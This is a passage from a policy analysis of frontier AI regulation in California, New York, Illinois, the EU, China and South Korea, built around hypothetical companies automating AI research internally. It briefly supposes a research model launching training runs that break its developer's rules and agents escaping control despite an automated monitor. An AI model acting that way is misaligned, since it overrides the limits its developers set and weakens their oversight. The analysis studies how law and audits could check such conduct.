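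But a vague standard has some advantages. It can cover dangers that legislators failed to foresee. California's precise list of critical safety incidents, for example, did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator could also have clarified the standard over time, and SB 1047 would have required the state to publish guidance every year.

Gluck overstates New York's ban by calling it "strict liability", which normally means a company must pay for harm however careful it was. The Attorney General would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. The June bill also protected developers when somebody else did the damage. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, the harm would count only if the developer had been a substantial factor, could have prevented it, and could have foreseen the misuse as a "probable consequence". A developer might reasonably argue that a one-in-a-thousand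 chance of misuse is not probable, even if the result would be catastrophic.

SB 1047 was tougher, allowing punitive damages and voiding contracts that tried to shift liability to customers. It would have mattered most to companies that publish their models' weights. Sherman warned that the bill would jeopardise the open models on which start-ups and small businesses rely. Developers would have had to take reasonable care over copies of their models and many modified versions, so they would have had to consider what strangers might do with the weights before publishing them. Some companies would probably have decided against publishing, which would have been a real loss to start-ups. But publication can't be undone, so it would make little sense to wait for harm before applying the standard.

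### Companies A and B under the three texts

The table assumes that both companies do at least some of their work with the model in New York.

| | SB 1047 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before or at the start of training | A and B need security, a safety protocol and a shutdown capability | No duties | A registers and publishes a framework |
| Internal research | A and B must assess the model first, and may not use it if the risk is unreasonable | A and B need a protocol and safeguards, and may not use it if the risk is unreasonable | A sends the state summaries; B may carry on |
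| Outside audit | Every year for A and B | None | None |
| Sale of A's small model | Probably no duties | Probably no duties | No duties |
| Maximum fine | $40 million, then $120 million, for A or B | $10 million, then $30 million, for A or B | $1 million, then $3 million, for A; none for B |

Even New York's rule on distillation would not have covered A's small model. At about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, the model would cost $2.4 million to train, less than half the $5 million minimum. If A kept its large model out of New York, neither version of RAISE would cover it.

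Under the amended law, B has to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it faces no fine for failing to do either. Under SB 1047 and the June bill, B would have had the same duties as A.

Even so, the two bans might not have stopped the research. The Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that using a model to design its successor created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. A would reply that only its own staff could use the model and that the company screened everything its agents did. The best evidence against A would probably be its own test results. SB 1047 would have given an outside auditor access to those results every year, while New York's June bill would have left them in A's files.

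## Illinois's audit requirement

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires frontier developers to give an outside auditor access to their files every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Most of the act follows earlier state laws, and the audit is its main addition. The safety framework and the $500 million revenue test are in both California's and New York's laws, and the register of large developers comes from New York's.

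### Which duties start in 2027 and which in 2028

Published summaries disagree about which duties start in 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* mentions that start date only for the audit, while Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives it for many of the main duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) seems to give it for release reports and incident reports as well.

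The Act sets start dates for only three of developers' duties: registration in 2027, and the framework and the audit in 2028. An Illinois bill that passes before June 1 without an effective date takes effect the following January 1, according to FindLaw's *Bills passed before June 1*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the legislature had passed SB 315 by May 29, so the other duties should start in January 2027.

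| Duty | Starts | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and pay a share of the state's costs | January 1, 2027 | Yes, if it develops or operates the model in Illinois | No |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 | Yes | Yes, but with no fine for failing to |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | January 1, 2027 | Yes | No |
| Publish a report when releasing a frontier model | January 1, 2027 | Never due, because it never releases the large model | Never due |
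| Publish and follow a safety framework | January 1, 2028 | Yes | No |
| Hire an auditor every year | January 1, 2028 | Yes | No |

A company that becomes a large frontier developer after the audit duty begins has 90 days before the duty applies to it.

### The auditor's independence and access

Senate Republican leader John Curran complained that nothing in the first version of the audit clause would stop "my next-door neighbor" from acting as an auditor (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Legislators then added requirements. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results.

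The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would clearly give an audit firm one, but a consulting contract might not. The Act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, or require a waiting period before an auditor takes a job with a company they have audited. The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest held by the people who worked on it, which suggests that the Act allows some.

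The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to test a model or interview staff.

Employees who speak to an auditor have uncertain protection. The Act's own whistleblower section covers disclosures to the state, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but doesn't mention auditors. A separate change to Illinois's general Whistleblower Act protects any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith, and doesn't limit whom they can tell. That change would probably cover a researcher who told an auditor that the company had broken a promise in its framework, but not one who described a dangerous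 practice that the framework allowed.

### Publication and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The Act entitles these two offices only to a redacted version, even on request. Redactions can remove a lot, as Anthropic's did from METR's assessment of the company's research.

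As in New York, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer commits a violation if, for example, it fails to have an independent audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The agency can separately charge $1,000 a day for a missing registration. A bad audit report could give the Attorney General evidence of a violation, but isn't itself one. The Act doesn't provide for an order to stop development, although it preserves remedies under other laws.

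These sums are small next to the $200 million we assumed a month's delay would cost Company A. If A expected an honest audit to force such a delay, it would save money by skipping the audit and paying the fine, though it would then have to explain to customers and investors why it had no audit.

### Compliance with a framework and adequacy of a framework

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of review in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company follows its safety framework. In an adequacy review, the outsider judges whether the framework, and how the company carries it out, are good enough for the risks.

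SB 315 requires an auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied with the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10 of the Act. Section 10 contains the rules on the framework, release reports, summaries of internal risk and false statements. Incident reporting, registration and whistleblower protection are in other sections. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act, which is broader than the text requires. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes an audit of the framework requirements, which is narrower.

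An auditor would therefore start by checking that the company has published a framework that covers all ten required topics. The auditor would then check that the company followed the framework, updated it, and made its reports honestly and on time. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the company's danger threshold is too high or its safeguards too weak. One of the ten topics is how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations", but the auditor only has to check that the company carried out that review as described. The auditor's recommendations are also supposed to be about improving compliance.

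The auditor has some room for judgement. The report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power. The Act also copies California's definition of a framework, so an auditor could reject a document that mitigated nothing, but a weak framework would still pass.

Suppose A promises in its framework to test once a year whether its model can automate AI research. The framework classifies the model as dangerous only if it can replace the entire research staff without human help. A runs the test in March, the model falls just short, and A's researchers keep letting it launch training runs. The auditor confirms the date and the score and reports substantial compliance.

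A more careful rival promises to test its model every two weeks and completes 24 of the 26 tests. Its auditor may report two deviations. If each missed test counts as a violation, the Attorney General could seek up to $4 million from the rival, even though it tested its model 24 times as often as A did.

### What a compliance audit can still do

A company can easily break a promise that nobody checks, so a compliance audit can improve safety even if the auditor never assesses whether the promise is adequate. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. They also note that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. This research comes from other industries, but audits seem likely to have similar effects at AI companies. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor could have searched OpenAI's internal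 records for evidence of how the company had interpreted its own rule before the release.

Audits may also affect competition. Some developers define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. If audits show that a competitor is keeping its promises, a developer has less excuse for relaxing its own.

Audits may also draw attention to weak promises. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) gives the example of a company writing that "we may also solicit external expert input". The company can follow that sentence by doing nothing, so no auditor could find a breach. If an auditor published this observation, journalists and legislators could use it. But the Act doesn't require auditors to criticise vague wording, which anyone can already find by reading the framework. The risk of a bad audit gives companies another reason to promise less.

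Readers may also take "substantially complied" to mean "safe". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors see their job as more modest. The audit is therefore most useful for companies whose frameworks already contain firm commitments.

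### Whether enough auditors exist

NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued in its request for a veto that the auditing standards, certifying bodies and methods required by the bill "simply do not exist". It feared that companies would face millions of dollars in penalties for failing to meet an impossible requirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for auditors and standards.

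Brundage and colleagues partly support the objection. They found no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. They also estimated that specialist evaluation organisations and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20.

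But the law requires few audits. Brookings estimated that California's law, which has the same thresholds, covers about five to eight companies. If an audit took ten people three months, eight audits would take 20 person-years. That seems feasible by 2028, even though many of the experts work for governments. An accounting firm could also qualify by hiring specialists, and Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing one of the four largest firms with an evaluation organisation. Latham & Watkins still expects a shortage of auditors at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence.

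Having so few potential clients makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and seven developers might be nearly the whole industry. A large accounting firm could easily meet that limit, but it might also sell consulting services to the same developers.

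### Who pays the auditor

Under SB 315, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues think banning fees that depend on the audit's result isn't enough, because an auditor may still fear losing next year's contract or its access to the company. They cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Several of the colleagues work at organisations that could win audit contracts, including METR and Apollo Research. This is a reason for some caution about their case for more auditing, but it makes their warnings about auditors' pay more credible.

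After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation. Conflicts of interest remain a problem in financial auditing despite such oversight, and Illinois provides even less oversight of AI auditors. The Act doesn't expressly let the state accredit or disqualify auditors, and it sets no penalty for careless auditing. It does require the lead auditor to sign the report, a practice that research has found to improve financial audits.

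Insurers could pay the auditors instead, or a regulator could pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and did not recommend one. Illinois already charges large frontier developers for the cost of administering the Act, so legislators could use the same system to pay auditors. If developers also stopped choosing their auditors, they could not reward a lenient one with another contract.

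### The politics of the bill

The Senate passed the bill 52–5 and the House passed it unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring and Schweikert. OpenAI and Anthropic testified in support. Anthropic also asked for amendments, as did the state's emergency agency, Senate Republicans and the nonprofit Secure AI. The resulting changes included the delay from 2027 to 2028 and the tighter rules on auditors.

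OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier disagreed over AI bills in Illinois. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for catastrophes that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Fortune (2026), and supported a different bill that required public safety and child protection plans. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane later called the company's blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight and said it had never supported the liability shield.

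Several trade associations opposed SB 315 because of the audits. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST*, Bos (2026) asked Pritzker on behalf of NetChoice to veto the bill or at least remove the audit clause. CCIA also objected specifically to the audits in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). A representative of TechNet, another trade group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards. That objection would be stronger if the Act required an adequacy review instead of a compliance review.

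Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, argued that audits would be expensive for start-ups with few or no lawyers. The $500 million revenue threshold exempts nearly all of these start-ups, though Kudon expects more companies to cross it as the industry grows.

Both sides linked the large developers' support to hopes for a national standard. OpenAI said such a standard would focus on the most capable models and leave smaller companies free to innovate. Kudon replied that the audit clause broke the plan for three states to follow the same rules. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, welcomed the bill but worried that its modest requirements might become the long-term norm.

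OpenAI's and Anthropic's support is good evidence that audits are workable, since both companies would have to undergo them, but weaker evidence that audits would change what either company does. A developer that already follows its framework has little to lose from a compliance audit, and may gain if its rivals have to prove that they follow theirs.

### Company A's first audit

Company B has no revenue, so it would never need an auditor. Company A would need one, and the auditor would be the first outsider with a legal right to see its unredacted safety records. The published audit report might reveal that A's large model existed, unless A redacted that fact as a trade secret.

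The audit's timing could make it much less useful. Suppose A's nine months of automated research run from January to September 2028. The Act requires A to hire an auditor annually but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the report might not arrive until after the research ended. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend extra reviews after major changes.

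Even an earlier audit could miss a model that A had hidden. Brundage and colleagues think auditors cannot yet rule out serious deception by the company they audit. To find a hidden model, an auditor would need a reliable account of how A had used its computing power. Such an account is technically hard to produce, so the first auditors would probably have to trust A's own list of models.

If the auditor did find in April that the model was launching training runs that broke A's own rules, A would have 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy. The Attorney General could sue A for up to $1 million for a first violation. Meanwhile, A could amend its framework to let the model launch such runs, as it could under California's law, and continue the research.

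## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

If an Illinois auditor found that Company A had broken its own framework, the company could rewrite the framework and continue. That would be harder under the European Union's AI Act, because the European Commission can evaluate a powerful model itself, demand stronger safeguards and require the developer to take the model off the EU market. But the Act grew out of product safety law, and its duties depend on some link to Europe. It is also unsettled whether those duties cover a model that only its developer's staff use.

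### High-risk uses and general-purpose models

Much of the Act concerns "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Like Colorado's 2024 law, these rules depend on what a system is for, so a developer can train a model of any size without triggering them. The list of high-risk uses does not include AI research, and the rules would not affect A's nine months of internal work. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

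Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, whatever people use the models for. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, says legislators added these duties late, after critics complained that the draft did not address models like GPT. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus left them in place. Developers generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

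### Which models pose a "systemic risk"

The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes risks of major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious harm to public health. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the US threshold. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests. Company A's and Company B's large models each took 40 times the EU threshold to train, so neither company would have a strong argument.

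The Act has no revenue test, so B's lack of income would not exempt it. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model that falls below the threshold, using benchmarks and other indicators of capability. It can change the threshold without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months.

Slaughter and May still sees gaps. The Commission cannot designate a specialised model, even one that excels at finding flaws in critical software or at biological research. And under the Commission's guidelines, the computation used to train a large "teacher" model does not count towards the total for a smaller model distilled from it. A's small model would therefore probably stay below the threshold, unless the computation used to generate its training data pushed the total above it. The Commission could still designate the small model,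 but it would first have to discover that the model was unusually capable.

### What developers must do

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. For the small number of models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires developers to test the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and other attacks.

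Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of these models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. A company that plans to sell a frontier model in Europe therefore has this duty while it is still developing the model.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the rules in more detail. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and manage systemic risk throughout a model's life. They must re-evaluate a model after certain changes, such as a large increase in computation or access to new tools. Unlike California's SB 53, the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

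As Pistillo notes, the Code also requires signatories to stop developing, selling or using a model unless they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. But Kwon and Casper point out that signatories set their own risk tiers and acceptance criteria. A developer could decide that the risk of losing control of its research agents is acceptable as long as an automated monitor checks their actions, and continue development on that basis.

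A developer that followed such a framework would have complied with SB 53. In the EU, the Commission could still conclude that the monitor was inadequate, because Article 55 imposes the legal duty to mitigate risk and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act therefore comes closer than SB 53 to a sufficiency standard, although it does not state how much risk is too much.

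### Reports that depend on release

When a signatory places a model on the market, it must give a detailed Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report includes evaluation results and describes how the developer has used the model to build or oversee other models. It also describes how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including by using other AI systems. This information would be excellent evidence about automated research, but Kwon and Casper note that developers have to submit the report only if they place the model on the market. For a model that stays internal, the AI Office mainly gets the safety framework, which describes the developer's processes only in general terms.

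The duty to report incidents depends less on whether a model is released. Signatories must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including serious cybersecurity breaches involving models that never go on sale. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, according to a story linked from Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. California's law did not cover that hack.

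### Who signed the Code

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show its compliance in some other way.

Slaughter and May thinks the Code goes further than the Act in many areas, so a company that has not signed the Code might have a good argument that the Act requires less of it. The Omnibus has also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal legal act, on the grounds that such codes have limited legal effect. Developers can still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

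### Whether internal use is covered

The Act does not expressly mention internal deployment. Whether the Act covers it depends on several provisions, most of them in *Article 2 Scope*, and on Recital 97 in the preamble.

| Provision | What it covers | Consequence for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1) | Companies that place a general-purpose *model* on the EU market, or that place an AI *system* on the market or put it into service there | A model counts only once it is on the market |
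| Article 3(11) | "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for a company's "own use in the Union" | Internal use of a system can count |
| Article 2(6) | Exempts models and systems built and used solely for scientific research and development | May exempt some internal research |
| Article 2(8) | Exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is on the market or in service | Exempts training by itself |
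| Recital 97 | Treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, but makes an exception for some internal processes | Each side can cite it |

The difference between a model and a system matters here. A model is roughly the trained weights. A system also includes whatever lets the model act, such as software tools, an interface and access to data.

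Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, argues that the Act covers most internal use. A model cannot do much research until its developer connects it to code, computing power and other tools, which makes it part of a system. When staff in the EU start using that system, the developer has put it into service for its own use under Article 3(11). Under Recital 97, the model in that system counts as placed on the market, so the developer must comply with Article 55.

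Pistillo also points to an odd result of the opposite view. If the Act covered internal systems but not internal general-purpose models, it could apply to a company's weaker AI tools while leaving out its most powerful ones. This is a good argument about what the law should achieve, but a weaker one about what legislators agreed to, since they may have deliberately given general-purpose models lighter rules.

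The contrary reading starts with Article 2(1), which covers systems that a company markets or puts into service, but mentions only marketing for general-purpose models. That difference would be strange if legislators had meant internal use of a model to count too. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose model, also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A could argue that this exclusion applies to its large model.

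Recital 97 helps this side as well. It exempts a developer's own model when used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The two statements are hard to reconcile for a model like A's. A recital can help a court interpret the law but cannot override its articles, so relying heavily on Recital 97 weakens Pistillo's argument too.

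The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give some support to the broader reading, because they list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. A court would probably read that example together with the exception in Recital 97. A could struggle to use the exception, because it needs the large model to make the small one it sells. B would have a better claim to it, since B provides nothing to anybody.

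### Research and training

A and B might also say that they are doing scientific research, which Article 2(6) exempts. But the Act's Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and the Act defines neither term. Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes developing a substance further or scaling up its production.

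By analogy, scientific AI research would include training a small model to behave deceptively so that researchers can study deception. Work on better training methods or more efficient use of chips would be product-oriented, and so would most of A's automated research. B's research would probably also count as product-oriented, even though B has no product, because its purpose is to build more capable models.

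The analogy has limits. Physicists do scientific research with enormous machines, so the scale of a project may be a poor guide to its purpose. EU data protection law also interprets scientific research broadly, including privately funded work and technological development. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) concedes that the Commission might choose a wider interpretation that includes very large AI projects. In that case, the exemption could become a large loophole.

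Article 2(8) exempts development before a model is released or used internally, but the Code asks developers to manage risk from the start. Pistillo reconciles the two by treating the early duties as part of the rules for models that the Act covers anyway. On that view, a company has to manage risk during training if it plans to sell the model in the EU, but not if it never sells or uses the model there.

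### A model used only in US offices

The argument for covering internal use is much weaker if the model stays outside Europe, because Article 3(11) refers to a company's own use "in the Union". If A's large model runs in Texas and only A's American staff can use it, A has not put it into service in the EU. If A gave the same research agent to engineers in Paris, Pistillo's argument would apply.

Article 2(1) also covers foreign companies when people in the EU use a system's output. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs automated research abroad and shares the results with its European staff. Slaughter and May thinks this provision could be extremely broad, since a single AI-generated post shared on European social media might make the original provider subject to the Act. The Commission has said that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not by itself trigger the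 Act's transparency duties.

Even if sharing research results triggered the provision on output, the consequences might be small, because that provision applies to AI systems and doesn't mention general-purpose models. A would therefore have to follow the rules for systems, and the strictest of those concern high-risk uses, which do not include AI research. To apply Article 55, the Commission would still have to show that A had placed the large model on the EU market.

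The Commission's best chance would come when A started selling its small model in Europe. It could argue that A had placed the large model on the market too, because A had used it in an internal process essential to a European product. No court has tested this argument, and it would come too late to affect the nine months of research, though it might affect A's next project.

### Military and open-source exemptions

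The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. If a company used one system for both defence work and commercial research, the exemption would not cover the commercial research. But it might cover an entire project in which a government pays a company to automate AI research solely for defence. The exemption refers to systems, so it is less clear whether it also covers a general-purpose model inside an exempt system.

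The Act's open-source exemptions do little to weaken its rules on frontier models. Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. Article 53 excuses developers of open models from some paperwork, but not if the model poses a systemic risk. A company that published the weights of a model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP in the EU would still have to assess and mitigate the model's risks. The Commission could order the company to withdraw the model, but that would not remove copies other people had already made.

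### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

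For A, 3% of turnover is $600 million, well above the $200 million we assumed a month's delay would cost. B has no turnover, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, less than half a percent of the money it has raised.

The Commission's strongest powers, such as ordering a model's withdrawal from the market, don't affect a developer that sells nothing in Europe. The Commission also has no express power to halt a training run in the United States. If the Act does cover an internal model, the power to require safeguards, backed by a fine, would be more useful.

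The AI Office prefers to start with what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" and says it may use its formal powers if these are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies after a series of incidents at AI labs. The requests covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright.

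The Commission's tone has also become sharper. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, however, no fine, restriction or recall had been reported under the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's investigation of X over sexualised images made with its Grok tool, opened in January, falls under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

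The Commission's enforcement of that law also suggests how quickly it may enforce the AI Act. The law's main duties for very large platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. But according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, none of the Commission's early cases led to a fine in the first year. If AI Act cases take as long, A could finish nine months of research before the Commission reached a decision.

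### The AI Office's resources

In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they also work on matters other than frontier safety. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them, and the office's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying and controlling AI systems. GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act* describes a confidential channel that the office has opened for whistleblowers at AI companies. A whistleblower could use it to tell the office about an internal model that a company had not reported.

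The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. It also adds to the office's work by making it the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on the company's own model.

For those systems, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until it complies, which for A would be up to about $2.7 million a day. Inspectors could visit A's Paris office if engineers there used the research agent, but they could not enter A's offices or data centres in the United States.

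These powers are much greater than those California or New York has over frontier developers. Slaughter and May still considers the Act's approach to testing fairly weak because it generally relies on developers to test their own models. The firm thinks pre-release testing by third parties could have more force.

### Late releases in Europe

Companies have sometimes released models later in Europe than in the United States, but these delays do not by themselves show that EU law constrains them. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU.

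The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay or non-release. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law and its limits on training with personal data. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, so they think the EU's higher rate is probably due to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the eight-year period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

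The study provides good evidence about European customers' access to AI, but little evidence of whether the law constrains development. For example, Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, the highest-ranked model at the time. Anthropic had already trained the model and could use it internally during the wait. European developers also got access through Anthropic's programming interface on the same day as Americans.

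The AI Act may have an effect even though the study found no delays caused by it. If a company spent an extra month testing a model to comply with Article 55 and then released it everywhere at once, the study would record no European delay. Conversely, a company that kept a model out of Europe to avoid the Act would add to the count of non-releases, but might still develop the model in the same way.

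Measuring how much the rules constrain companies would require evidence from inside those companies, such as whether they changed their safeguards or postponed using models internally. The AI Office may get some of this evidence through its information requests.

### What Companies A and B would have to do

| Activity | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Train the large model in the US, with no plan to sell or use it in the EU | Probably no duties | Probably no duties |
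| Use it only in US offices | Probably no duties | Probably no duties |
| Let staff in an EU office use it | Article 55 duties, if Pistillo is right | Less certain, because B provides no product or service |
| Sell the small distilled model in the EU | Article 53 duties, and Article 55 duties if the model crosses the threshold or the Commission designates it | Does not arise |
| Maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models | $600 million | €15 million |

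A could probably avoid Article 55 during its nine months of research by keeping the large model away from its European offices. It wouldn't have to give up European customers, since it could still sell them the small model afterwards. The AI Office could then learn what had happened, because selling the small model would require A to describe in its technical documentation where the training data came from. Officials who read that another model had written the data could ask A about that model.

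B has no such connection to Europe. If it opened a laboratory in Paris and let researchers there use the model, it could come under the same duties as A, because the Act has no revenue test. The Commission would first have to find out that the model existed, and then overcome B's argument that its work was purely internal.

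## China's and South Korea's AI laws

China's main rules for generative AI expressly exclude companies that build and use a model without offering it to the public. Company B would hardly need to argue for an exemption there, whereas in Europe it would have to argue that its use of a model is purely internal. South Korea's AI Basic Act, by contrast, specifically regulates the most powerful models, whatever people use them for, but a company that violates it risks a fine of only about $20,000.

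### China's exclusion for research and internal use

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Seven government bodies issued them, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Article 2 applies the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It excludes companies and research institutions that "research, develop, and use generative AI technology, but have not provided" such services to the public. The quotation is from the China Law Translate version reproduced in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

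The EU Act exempts scientific research, so a European regulator could argue that A's agents are doing commercial work instead. China's Measures exempt use as well as research, and they set no limit on the model's computation or capability. If A were a Chinese company, all nine months of its automated research would fall outside the Measures. B would also stay outside them as long as it gave no one else access to its model.

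Regulators consulted on a draft in April 2023. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, found the final version more tolerant of immature services and more encouraging of innovation than the draft.

Article 7 of the Measures does cover training. It requires providers to use lawfully obtained data and foundation models in pretraining and later training, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis for using personal information. But a "provider" is someone who offers a service, so these rules would affect A only when it launched its small model. As in the EU, questions about the training data could then reveal the large model, but only after the research was over. A's earlier use of the large model would not have broken the Measures.

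### Control at the point of launch

China's powers are much stronger once a company offers a model to the public. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. That would include a general chatbot but probably not a tool for writing product descriptions. The article doesn't explicitly require these steps before launch, but Chinese regulators have made companies wait for approval. Baidu, for example, opened Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August 2023, after receiving approval.

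Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", keep out content that threatens the state, prevent discrimination and improve accuracy. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, report it and correct the model, for example by retraining. Officials can suspend a service in serious cases and block foreign services that break the rules. None of these provisions concerns a model's ability to design its successor.

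A company that expects these checks has a reason to prepare for them during training, for instance by filtering its data. Control over release can therefore affect how Chinese companies train models for the public, but it gives them little reason to train less capable models and gives B no reason to change anything.
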